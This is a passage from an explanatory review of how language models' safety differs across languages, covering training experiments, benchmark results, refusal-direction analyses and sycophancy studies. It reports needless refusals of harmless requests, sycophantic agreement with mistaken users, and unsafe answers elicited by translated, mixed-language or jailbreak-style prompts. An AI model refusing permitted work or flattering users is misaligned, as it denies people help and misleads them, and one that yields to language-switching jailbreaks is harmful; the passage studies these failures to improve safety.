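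Training had two steps. In fine-tuning, examples of refusing harmful requests made up 10.5% of the training weight, examples of answering harmless ones 16%, and general instructions the remaining 73.5%. In the second step, DPO, the fine-tuned model wrote several replies to each prompt and a judge model labelled them. Each pair ranked a refusal above an unsafe answer if the prompt was harmful, and a helpful answer above a refusal if it was harmless. When the model hadn't refused a harmless prompt, the team used a special instruction to make it produce a refusal for the pair. By this stage Apertus hardly ever complied with harmful prompts, so 91% of its 58,272 pairs concerned harmless ones, and DPO mostly trained it not to refuse them.

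The team ran both steps on four models that their developers had already post-trained. The table shows average results across 60 languages on test prompts built from a separate set of 200 harmful requests.

| Model | Stage | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | As released | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3 |
| | Fine-tuned | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3 |
| | Then DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4 |
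| Apertus 1.5 8B | As released | 2.3% | 23.2% | 80.2 |
| | Fine-tuned | 3.0% | 13.5% | 72.8 |
| | Then DPO | 1.3% | 6.0% | 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | As released | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0 |
| | Fine-tuned | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6 |
| | Then DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | As released | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0 |
| | Fine-tuned | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9 |
| | Then DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5 |

Both versions of Apertus improved on both errors, which is hard to achieve, but mathematics scores fell. Apertus-8B lost 13 points on grade-school problems in fine-tuning and regained only about one with DPO, while its score on a broad knowledge test finished unchanged. The team suspects that the quality of the general instruction data and the strength of the fine-tuning caused the loss. If so, multilingual safety training doesn't inherently weaken mathematics, though a student using this model for homework would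 still notice the loss.

Training had a different side effect on Olmo, which began refusing far more harmless prompts in some languages but not in English. As released, Olmo answered only 1.3% of harmful English prompts unsafely and refused 10.3% of harmless ones. Across all languages, it answered 21.5% of harmful prompts unsafely and refused 2.7% of harmless ones. A model that hasn't learned to refuse in a language makes few needless refusals in it. After both training steps, Olmo's over-refusal rate was almost unchanged in English, at 10.1%, but had risen from 0.4% to about 44% in Estonian and from 0.3% to 45% in Swahili. Because unsafe answers fell in those two languages, an evaluation that measured only unsafe answers would have shown a clear success for their speakers.

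Two checks weaken that result a little. The team rechecked two models, Apertus and Llama, with a second judge that counted only full refusals, and most of the increase after fine-tuning disappeared. Many of the "refusals" were therefore partial or heavily hedged answers. If the same is true of Olmo, its users would often have got some answer, though perhaps less than they needed. The reviewers' doubts about whether the prompts labelled harmless really were also apply, but they can't explain why the refusal rate rose so sharply on the same prompts.

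Llama's over-refusal rate ended close to where it began on MSafeTemp's own harmless prompts, but it rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate set of requests meant to sound harmful without being so. The judge classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as actually harmful, so the ideal score there isn't zero. Even so, a model trained on one kind of harmless prompt may not do as well on another.

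### Languages that the training left out

MSafeTemp's training data had no safety examples in 16 of the 60 test languages, yet the unsafe-answer rate across those 16 combined fell almost as much as it did across the others. The figures below are for translated prompts and exclude English.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 left-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
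| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

This is the best evidence here that training on many languages also helps speakers of languages left out of the training data. But the left-out languages weren't a random sample. Bosnian is very close to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician is close to Portuguese, all of which were in the training data. Catalan, Belarusian and Luxembourgish also had close relatives there.

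On Apertus, carry-over was weakest for two large African languages without training data. Hausa fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% and Zulu from 12.4% to 9.7%, while the other 14 untrained languages averaged 1.4%, close to the trained group. Three African languages with training data fell much further: Yoruba from 26.7% to 1.2%, Amharic from 31.8% to 1.3% and Swahili from 13.9% to 1.4%. Swahili and Zulu are both Bantu languages, so training on a related language did not guarantee a large improvement. Zulu improved much more on Llama, from 26.9% to 6.4%, which again suggests that the result depends on the model as well as the language.

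The tendency to refuse can also carry over more than the judgement of when to refuse. In Irish, which was left out of the training, Apertus's rate of unsafe answers fell from 10.6% to 1.8%, but its rate of needless refusals rose from 3.5% to 12.0%. Both rates changed in the same directions in Basque. Both languages ended with more needless refusals than English, where the rate fell from 20.8% to 6.2%.

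*How I Aligned Your Model* reports no run on the English part of the data alone. Some of the gain in Welsh or Nepali might therefore have come from better English examples, or from the DPO step, with no help from the other 43 languages. The results show that the training as a whole carried over to languages it left out, but not how many languages it needed or which ones.

### Mixing data or merging models

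The MSafeTemp team varied the share of safety data as well as the share of each language. Starting from the pretrained Apertus-8B, it trained one version on the full mixture, about a quarter of which was safety data, and another on safety data alone, without general instructions. After DPO, the safety-only version's rate of unsafe answers was only 0.7 percentage points lower (0.8% against 1.5%). But it refused more harmless requests (12.2% against 7.7%) and scored much lower on following instructions (39.2 against 66.9).

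A developer can also avoid mixing the data at all. In model merging, it trains a separate copy of the same model on each group's data and then combines the copies' parameters. The simplest method is a weighted average:

θ_merged = Σ w_g θ_g

For very short training, this makes no difference. If each copy takes one small step from the same starting point θ₀, then θ_g = θ₀ − η∇L_g, and the average is

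Σ w_g θ_g = θ₀ − η Σ w_g ∇L_g

which is exactly the step that a single model would take on the mixed data. The methods part ways in longer training. A model trained on a mixture keeps adjusting to all the groups at once, while separate copies drift apart and meet only at the end. Nothing in the algebra says which is better.

In the 2024 experiment *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, merging a model trained for safety with one trained for general tasks beat mixing the two kinds of data, by up to 10% on safety and 8% on general performance. Merging models trained on one language each reduced harmful answers by 7% and raised general performance by 4% across languages, compared with a mixture of the same data. These gains are modest, and the 10% and 8% figures are the best results among several merging methods, so they overstate the typical gain.

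Merging is practical for small languages because a team can train a copy of the model on Wolof later and merge it in without repeating the whole run. But someone still has to set the merging weights, which serve the same purpose as the shares in a data mixture. A language's copy with a weight of 0.02 has little effect on the average, however good it is.

### Why a model can miss what it would recognize in English

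Researchers have looked inside models to find where carry-over fails. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Prompts that the model treats alike have similar hidden states, so researchers can check whether a harmful request in Swahili has hidden states similar to those of the same request in English.

Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B groups prompts differently at different layers. In the early layers, prompts cluster by language. In the middle layers, they cluster by meaning, so a question about bomb-making falls in the same group whether it is in English, Swahili or Bengali. In the late layers, as the model prepares its output, the languages separate again. They argue that ordinary safety training ties refusal to the language-specific parts of this process. If so, a model could represent what a Swahili prompt means without connecting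 it to the refusals it learned in English.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small classifier on the middle layer where the model's representations depend most on meaning. The classifier learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using only English, Chinese and Korean. The researchers then trained the model to write its answer with the classifier's output as an extra input. On Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the rate of unsafe answers in Swahili to 13%, compared with 47% after DPO on the same languages. The training included no Swahili safety examples, so the model must already have had the information needed to spot most of the harmful Swahili prompts.

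Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic view from four African languages: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the refusal direction in English, r_en, as the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. They did the same in each other language ℓ and measured how much of the English direction reappears there:

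retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

A value of 100% would mean that harmfulness shifts the hidden state equally far along the English direction in both languages. Nearly all measured values were below 10%, and some were negative. The overall direction changed little between literal translations and localized versions of the prompts, so local references were not the main obstacle.

Swahili in Llama was the exception, with a retained share of about 27%. In Qwen2.5, the retained share for Swahili was −1%. These figures match the training results surprisingly well, because Llama's Swahili safety improved a lot after training in other languages, while Qwen's barely improved. Oppong and colleagues and Yang and colleagues worked separately and used different prompts. Two models and one language are too few to establish a rule, but the retained share might be an easy way to predict where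 carry-over will fail, and is worth checking in more languages.

Oppong and colleagues' measure is based on hidden states rather than answers, so it could miss a model that refuses in Hausa by way of some other direction. Their main figures also come from one fixed layer, which may not be the one where meaning is most widely shared across languages. That may be why the two studies differ on how much the languages have in common. Oppong and colleagues also studied only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and RefusEU's results at 70 billion suggest that much larger models may behave differently.

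Yang and colleagues also found that their classifier recognized harm in Swahili more accurately in models with better general knowledge in Swahili. Within one family of Qwen models, accuracy rose quickly with knowledge and then levelled off. Safety training can't carry over to a language the model doesn't understand, and models learn to understand languages mostly during pretraining.

### Is pretraining the real bottleneck?

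Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that safety added after pretraining cannot work properly in low-resource languages. Their central evidence is that reward models pick the better of two answers only 49–50% of the time in these languages, which is no better than chance. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would train the AI model on noise, however many prompts the developer added.

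If a developer could give Hausa a large share of the post-training prompts and Hausa speakers would still gain almost nothing, the thesis that post-training data decides who gets a well-behaved model would be badly weakened.

The 49–50% figure comes mainly from *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), as acknowledged in the position paper's call for replication. Shen and colleagues translated an English safety dataset into other languages and trained Llama 2 7B on all of them together, with the same examples in each. They then compared five high-resource languages with five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu.

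| Llama 2 7B | High-resource: unsafe | Low-resource: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the translated data | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning on equal amounts of data in each language reduced unsafe answers by 20 points in the high-resource languages but by only about 10 in the others. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't make the model safer even in that language. These results suggest that balancing the prompts across languages is not enough to make a model equally safe in all of them.

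Lucas and colleagues also stress that the pretrained model showed almost no gap between languages and that the gap opened only during safety training. But the small initial gap is compatible with either explanation, because a model that answers most harmful prompts unsafely in every language leaves little room for differences in safety between languages.

The figures also may not hold for languages in general. A translation model with 1.3 billion parameters produced all the training data, and its translations into Kamba or Igbo may have been poor. If translation blurs the difference between a good answer and a bad one, no reward model can learn to tell them apart. Even in the high-resource languages, reward-model accuracy was only 63–66%, so the task was hard or the labels were noisy to begin with. Llama 2 could also barely use the low-resource languages. Before safety training, it gave a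 relevant response to about a quarter of the prompts in them, and the unsafe-answer rates exclude the irrelevant responses.

Shen and colleagues tested the pretraining explanation directly by repeating the fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 that had received further pretraining on multilingual text. Unsafe answers fell by 2.4 points in the low-resource languages, from 70.6% to 68.2%, and by the same amount in the high-resource ones, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If the bottleneck were specific to low-resource languages, the gap should have narrowed, though the extra pretraining may have been too small to matter.

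The position paper's claim that reward models perform at chance regardless of scale goes beyond this evidence, because Shen and colleagues trained only 7-billion-parameter models, from a generation that is now more than three years old. Lucas and colleagues recommend "safety context distillation", in which a model learns from safe answers that it or another model gave under protective instructions. This remedy does not clearly belong to pretraining, because the Aya project, which obtained the 78–89% reductions in harm that they cite, applied it during fine-tuning.

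Lucas and colleagues also ran their own test, using 20 safety classifiers on harmful content in 50 dialects of English. Dialects share most of their pretraining text with standard American English, so translation and script can't explain a difference in accuracy. The classifiers averaged 67.1% accuracy on the dialects, against 82.8% on standard American English. Fine-tuning on dialect examples shrank this gap to 0.2 points or less. For six dialect communities, the classifiers still missed harmful content 5.6 to 6.4 points more often, which Lucas and colleagues take as support for their claim that post-hoc training is structurally ineffective. This does suggest that part of the problem resists fine-tuning, but the claim is hard to reconcile with fine-tuning having closed nearly all of the average gap.

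The MSafeTemp results are the strongest evidence against a general bottleneck. Post-training alone cut Apertus's unsafe answers by about 95% in Yoruba and Amharic, where it had data, but worked much less well in Hausa and Zulu, where it had none. One would expect this if the prompts were the limiting factor. The model did not simply refuse everything, at least in Amharic, where its over-refusal rate ended at 4.3%. DPO needs no separate reward model, so a bad one couldn't have affected the results, but the judge that labelled the answers still has to assess Yoruba accurately. When the team checked its judge against two others, agreement on what counts as unsafe was only moderate, and one of the two agreed with it least in low-resource languages.

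Apertus, however, had unusually broad multilingual pretraining, while Olmo's was overwhelmingly English. Both models received safety training on the same data in the same proportions, with Amharic among the languages. The training nearly eliminated Apertus's unsafe answers to Amharic speakers, but Olmo's unsafe-answer rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The Olmo figure may be unreliable, because in at least one language the judge could score fewer than 30 of the trained model's answers. One possible explanation for the rise is that Olmo's Amharic was at first too weak for it to answer harmful requests at all.

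## Unsafe answers, needless refusals and flattery by language

Training experiments show how the choice of prompts can change a model. But most people use released models whose training data they will never see, and tests of those models are the best guide to how they treat users. In these tests, models usually treat people who write in a language other than English worse, and the tests measure by how much. Some models show almost no gap between languages, and a few treat English speakers worse.

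### The first warnings

In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, puts the attack's success rate at 79% in low-resource languages and below 15% in high-resource ones.

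The 79% figure is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of several low-resource languages, so it applies to someone who keeps trying in different languages. A person who spoke one of those languages and asked once would have got a harmful answer less often.

A second 2023 study, by Yue Deng and three colleagues, is closer to the experience of ordinary users because it separates people who use another language to get around a refusal from people who simply write in their own. In the second group, speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to get harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. We can't tell from the ratio alone how common the harmful answers were, but it gave later researchers good reason to look for a gap between languages.

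Mixing languages within one request also made refusals less reliable. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which mixed-language attacks succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4. They point out that people in many African communities mix languages in everyday conversation, so a model that handles mixed text badly can also fail users who are not attempting an attack.

OpenAI has replaced these models several times since, and the rates are now history.

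### Eight open models in up to 60 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* provides the broadest recent comparison. The team used its template-based dataset, MSafeTemp, to test released models as well as to train them. One test starts from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, and covers 60 languages. The other starts from 500 requests in WildGuardMix, a public collection, and covers 44. In each language, the team also measured how often a model refused harmless requests with nearly the same wording.

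All figures are percentages, and lower is better. The English columns give the rate of unsafe answers to the original requests, and the translated columns give the average rate for their translations.

| Model | HarmBench: English | HarmBench: translated | HarmBench: over-refusal | WildGuard: English | WildGuard: translated | WildGuard: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
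| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 29.6 |

Olmo 3.1 32B is the clearest example of a model that looks safe when tested only in English. It gave no unsafe answers to the 200 English requests from HarmBench, but it answered 13.7% of the translated ones unsafely.

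With only 200 English requests, smaller gaps could be luck. A model that gives no unsafe answers to 200 requests could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%, by the usual rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of requests). Olmo's 13.7% is far above that. Apertus 8B's rise from 8.5% to 10.1% is less convincing, because a rate of 8.5% on 200 requests is uncertain by about four points either way. Adding languages doesn't help much, since the team compares each of them with the same 200 English answers. On WildGuard, the same model's rate rose from 4.3% to 10.5%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

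The columns also differ in wording, not just language. The English requests are the originals, while the translated ones come from templates that the team paraphrased and refilled with new names and terms. On WildGuard, all seven models that the team compared in this way gave more unsafe answers to the paraphrases than to the main translations, by up to 3.7 points. New wording might therefore explain a few points of the gaps there, but not the 11-point gap in Apertus 70B. Paraphrasing had no such effect on HarmBench, where Olmo's gap is widest.

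A model may answer a request safely with one name in it and unsafely with another. Depending on the model, 60% to 100% of the unsafe answers on WildGuard came from templates that the same model answered safely with other fillings. A test with only one filling per template would have missed roughly half of the templates that sometimes led to an unsafe answer.

#### Where the gap reverses or disappears

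Llama 3.3 70B was less safe in English, answering 26 of the 200 English HarmBench requests (13.0%) unsafely, compared with 5.3% of the translated ones. WildGuard shows a smaller difference in the same direction. Yoon and colleagues had also found this model slightly safer in Thai than in English. Good multilingual safety training could produce this pattern, but so could weak language skills, if the model's answers in some languages were too poor to help anyone do harm. We can't tell from the rates alone which explanation is right.

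Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 1% in every unsafe-answer column, so a gap between languages is not inevitable, at least for direct requests like these. It refused only 3.5% of the harmless prompts built from HarmBench, but 17.0% of those built from WildGuard.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was about as safe as Qwen but far less useful. It refused 31.8% of harmless requests on one test and 45.1% on the other. Some of those refusals may be sensible, since human raters endorsed only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Even if the other 35% of prompts were all doubtful and GPT-OSS-20B refused every one, about 10 points of its 45.1% would still be refusals of prompts that the raters considered harmless. Doubtful labels also can't explain the differences between models, since Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1 refused fewer than 8% of the same prompts. However, the doubtful labels make a very low refusal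 rate less impressive, because a model that refuses almost nothing may be answering some requests that a careful person would decline.

The 70-billion-parameter Apertus gave more unsafe answers to translated requests than the 8-billion-parameter one on both tests, although it refused fewer harmless requests. The later Apertus 1.5 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of translated HarmBench requests, down from 10.1% for the earlier version, but its over-refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. The two versions differ in much besides their safety data, so the table can't show which change was responsible.

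#### Local references and deliberate pressure

The team's localized prompts, which refer to real groups and events in the user's region, led to fewer unsafe answers than the translated ones in most models. For example, Llama's rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, and Apertus 70B's fell from 13.0% to 6.0%. Apertus 8B's rate rose from 10.1% to 12.2%.

Translated tests are not enough, because a developer could use them to measure the average rate of unsafe answers well and still miss many of the particular requests that go wrong. When the team kept the surrounding wording fixed, local and generic references led to unsafe answers about equally often, but largely on different requests. Of the requests that a model answered unsafely with at least one kind of reference, it answered only 40–45% unsafely with both. About 45% of the failures that appeared with just one kind appeared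 only with the local one.

The rates in the table, including Apertus 1.5's good result, are also only for people who ask plainly. The team tested a smaller set of localized requests with standard phrasings that people use to get past a refusal. With these phrasings, Apertus 1.5's unsafe-answer rate was 24.6%, compared with 1.8% for plain localized requests. Llama's was 10.3%, compared with 2.6%. Qwen3.5's stayed below 0.1%, but it refused 31.1% of harmless requests phrased in the same way.

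The gaps follow the developers' published data only loosely. Apertus 1.5's fine-tuning text included a far larger share of multilingual prompts than the mixture for a smaller Olmo 3 model, and Olmo 3.1 has a much wider gap. But Olmo's pretraining was also overwhelmingly English. The first Apertus models, whose pretraining covered far more languages, still gave two to four times as many unsafe answers to translated WildGuard requests as to the English originals. Broad pretraining evidently doesn't close the gap on its own, but comparing finished models can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to the choice of post-training prompts.

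### What is known about commercial models

Outsiders can test a commercial model only as a finished service, which often includes more than the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An unsafe answer from Fable in Swahili could therefore be a failure of either the model or its safeguards.

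Anthropic's July 2026 study *Claude’s values across models and languages* says that the evaluations in the company's system cards already find differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests. This confirms a gap in at least one leading commercial model family. We would need rates for each language to know how large the gap is and for whom.

#### Judging safety in 18 languages

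*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) evaluated five language models in 18 languages and gave GPT-5.2 the highest score for multilingual safety, 77.5%. The score is an average of four results on a content moderation task, in which the models read existing prompts and responses and decided whether each was safe. It does not measure how often GPT-5.2's own answers were safe.

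Each result is an F1 score, which combines two measures of a judge's accuracy:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of items the model labels unsafe that really are unsafe, and R is the share of unsafe items that it labels unsafe. Both equal 1 if the model makes no errors.

Scores on PolyGuardPrompt, a public benchmark in 17 languages, differed little between languages. When judging prompts, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 and Gemini 3 Pro between 0.83 and 0.90, and both scored highest in English. These results suggest that both models recognize an openly harmful request in Thai or Hindi almost as well as in English.

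The second benchmark, ML-Bench, bases its items on the AI rules and safety guidelines of countries where each language is spoken. The differences were larger on this benchmark. GPT-5.2 scored 0.91 on prompts in Arabic and Portuguese, 0.89 in English, 0.80 in Hindi and 0.74 in Japanese. Doubao 1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 0.45 in Chinese, 0.39 in English and 0.20 in Hindi.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as a divide between languages with more and fewer resources. Their scores fit that interpretation poorly, because Japanese is among the best-resourced languages and was GPT-5.2's worst, while Turkish and Arabic did well. A simpler explanation is that some languages' questions may just be harder, since each language has its own set, drawn from its own region's rules. Comparing languages would require scores on translations of the same questions.

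A model that judges safety perfectly may still give unsafe answers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an open model had the information it needed to recognize most harmful Swahili requests but still answered many of them. In a separate part of their study, which did score the models' own answers, Ma and colleagues report that under one attack, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered safely 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. Results from a single attack are weak evidence about everyday use, but they show that a gap this large can also occur in a widely spoken, high-resource language.

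#### GPT-5.2 in English and Swahili

The clearest comparison of one commercial model's behaviour in two languages concerns harmless requests. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 4,900 unfinished sentences in English and Swahili. Each began with a statement about a member of a social group, such as what that person tends to do, and the model had to complete it in under 30 tokens. The groups covered race, religion, gender, age, disability, nationality and three other characteristics.

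GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences, or 3.4%, and none of the Swahili ones. Of its refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini refused nothing in either language.

Refusals were probably much more frequent for some groups than the study suggests. It gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but each description appears to have been used in 50 sentences, so the rate should be a multiple of 2%. The figure does match a share of all refusals, because 30 of 169 is 17.8%. If that is what it measures, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English sentences about a Black person, or 60%, and none of the Swahili ones.

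Zhang and colleagues consider these refusals mistakes because the sentences are neutral and the requests are harmless. On that view, English speakers got worse service. But the sentences invite generalizations about whole groups, and GPT-5.2 produced a stereotype in 43.4% of the English cases and 44.8% of the Swahili ones, according to the model that judged the completions. Refusing is not obviously wrong when the likely alternative is a stereotype, which is what Swahili speakers got instead of a refusal.

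Most of the apparent difference in GPT-5.2's racial bias between English and Swahili could come from the difference in refusals. Its rate of stereotypes about race and ethnicity was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Swahili, and Zhang and colleagues present this 12-point gap as a shift in the model's bias. Their test statistics imply about 600 sentences on race and ethnicity in each language, including refusals. If the judge counted no refusal as a stereotype, about 235 of the 496 English sentences that GPT-5.2 completed contained a stereotype. That is 47%, which reduces the gap to about four points.

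The Swahili came from Google Translate, and native speakers found many errors in it, including a mistranslated word for a Sikh. Zhang and colleagues say these errors do not affect the refusal result. That is a little too strong, because a model is less likely to refuse a sentence that no longer names the group properly. Still, translation errors would have to prevent all 169 refusals to explain a count of zero.

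Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI caused this pattern by training GPT-5.2 to be careful about such sentences mainly in English, but they acknowledge that they can't observe the mechanism. A safeguard outside the model that reacts to English words would produce the same pattern. The result is still good evidence that the behaviour depends on the language of the request, because only the language changed.

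### Agreement with a mistaken user

A model can refuse the right requests and still give bad advice. GPT-OSS-20B answered only 0.4% of translated HarmBench requests unsafely. But Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which the same model recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for people. Nobody had asked for anything harmful, so a test of refusals would not have caught the bad advice.

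Sycophancy is another such failure. A model that agrees with whatever its user believes can politely confirm a dangerous mistake. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in six open models and 38 languages. They wrote prompts on 33 topics, from entertainment to drug use and illegal activities, and paired each prompt with two fixed replies, one that endorses the user's view and one that disagrees or declines. With 150 prompts per topic in each language, there were 188,100 choices per model.

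The models didn't write anything. Shah and colleagues computed how probable each model found the two replies, using the average log-probability per token:

S(x,y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is a reply with tokens t₁ to t_N. Dividing by N keeps a reply from scoring lower just because it is long. If the agreeing reply has the higher score, the model counts as sycophantic on that prompt. The table shows how often this happened in 19 high-resource languages, in 14 with less data, including Hindi and Tamil, and in five that are nearly absent from post-training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

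| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Nearly absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model chose the agreeing reply more often in the nearly absent languages than in the high-resource ones. The increase was almost as large on neutral topics as on those that Shah and colleagues class as safety-critical. In Qwen 2.5, for instance, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 points on safety-critical ones. The researchers conclude that speakers of the nearly absent languages get no extra protection where it matters most.

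A less alarming explanation for the same numbers is that the models are losing the ability to tell the two replies apart in the nearly absent languages. A model that understood no Khmer would be choosing between replies it can't read. If its choices were effectively random, it would count as sycophantic 50% of the time. In all six models, the rate for the nearly absent languages is closer to 50% than the rate for the high-resource languages, which is consistent with this. It would also explain why the topic makes so little difference.

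On safety-critical topics, several models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is too often for guessing alone to explain. But the fixed replies differ in wording as well as attitude, and a model might favour whichever one uses more common phrases. Shah and colleagues had a fair reason to use fixed replies, because the text that models write freely in these languages is often too garbled to judge. As a result, though, the study doesn't show what a model would write to a Khmer speaker. For that speaker, a model that can't tell good advice from bad is hardly better than one that flatters, but the developer would need to fix a different problem.

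#### Whether post-training is responsible

Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to gaps in the alignment data and to tokenizers that suit some languages badly. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and it may keep a common English word whole but cut a Khmer word into many fragments. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, languages with more fragments per word also had higher sycophancy rates.

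They call this causal evidence and write that inefficient tokenizers permanently limit how safe a model can be in a language. The study can't support that, because it trained no models and changed no tokenizers. A language with little text on the web tends to have a badly fitting tokenizer, little pretraining data and little post-training data, and any of the three would correlate with the result. Adding each language's family and script to their regression explained considerably more of the variation, but with only 38 languages, so many added categories would improve the fit somewhat even if they were irrelevant.

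Sarvam-M is the most interesting case for the role of post-training. The Indian company Sarvam AI built it by post-training an existing model from the French company Mistral. It does as well in the low-resource group, which includes several Indian languages, as in the high-resource group, but its rate almost triples in the nearly absent languages. Targeted work can protect the speakers it targets, but here it had no visible benefit for the others. Running the same test on the original Mistral model would come close to isolating the effect of post-training, but the study includes only a different, smaller Mistral model.

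### Warmth, rigour and candour

Flattery can also show in tone. Anthropic's July 2026 study analysed 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, with about 5,000 for each combination of three models and the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai. For each conversation, a Claude model marked which of 339 values Claude had expressed, such as encouragement, accuracy or harm reduction. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together and summarized them as four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigour, depth against brevity, and candour against execution. Candour here means openness about doubts and mistakes, and execution means a polished, confident answer.

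Claude's answers differed most between languages in how they balanced warmth against rigour. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was polite and playful and affirmed people's ideas and work. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English and readiest to admit its own errors in Dutch. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

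The study recorded which values Claude expressed but did not check whether its praise was deserved, so it does not show that the warmth was sycophancy. The Hindi speaker may have got the same substance in a kinder form. The pattern still deserves attention, because a sycophantic model also affirms people's work and declines to challenge their assumptions. Using the same tone in every language might not be better, since conversational norms differ and Anthropic says it doesn't know how much of the variation its users want.

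The differences are small compared with how much ordinary conversations vary. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that the four axes together capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after Anthropic's statistical adjustments. In Anthropic's comparison of models, the most deferential, Sonnet 4.6, and the most cautious, Opus 4.7, are 0.38 standard deviations apart on the axis from deference to caution. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. Users notice that difference, but Sonnet 4.6 would still be more cautious about 39% of the time.

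Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so differences in what Hindi speakers ask about don't fully explain the result. But the researchers could only adjust for what they recorded. People who write to Claude in Hindi may differ from those who write in Russian in age, profession or mood, and Claude may respond to those differences. The labels may also be biased, because Sonnet 4.6 assigned them and may detect warmth more easily in some languages than in others. According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages and could not rule out some remaining bias.

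Anthropic writes that it doesn't yet know which properties of its training data cause the differences. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with a lot of data, and that the kind of text matters too, since one language's data might contain more professional writing than another's. Either imbalance could arise in pretraining or post-training.

Post-training can probably shift a model's warmth and caution. Anthropic says that each Claude model reflects a somewhat different approach to character training, the part of post-training that shapes a model's manner, and the models' positions on the axes match the manner that users and staff had noticed. This doesn't show whether post-training also created the difference between Hindi and Russian. Anthropic could test that by changing the languages of the character-training data and checking whether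 the differences shift when one model gets the same requests in all 20 languages. Its listed next steps include a related experiment, adjusting the character training and measuring whether Claude's values shift as intended.

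## English dialects and users' stated identity

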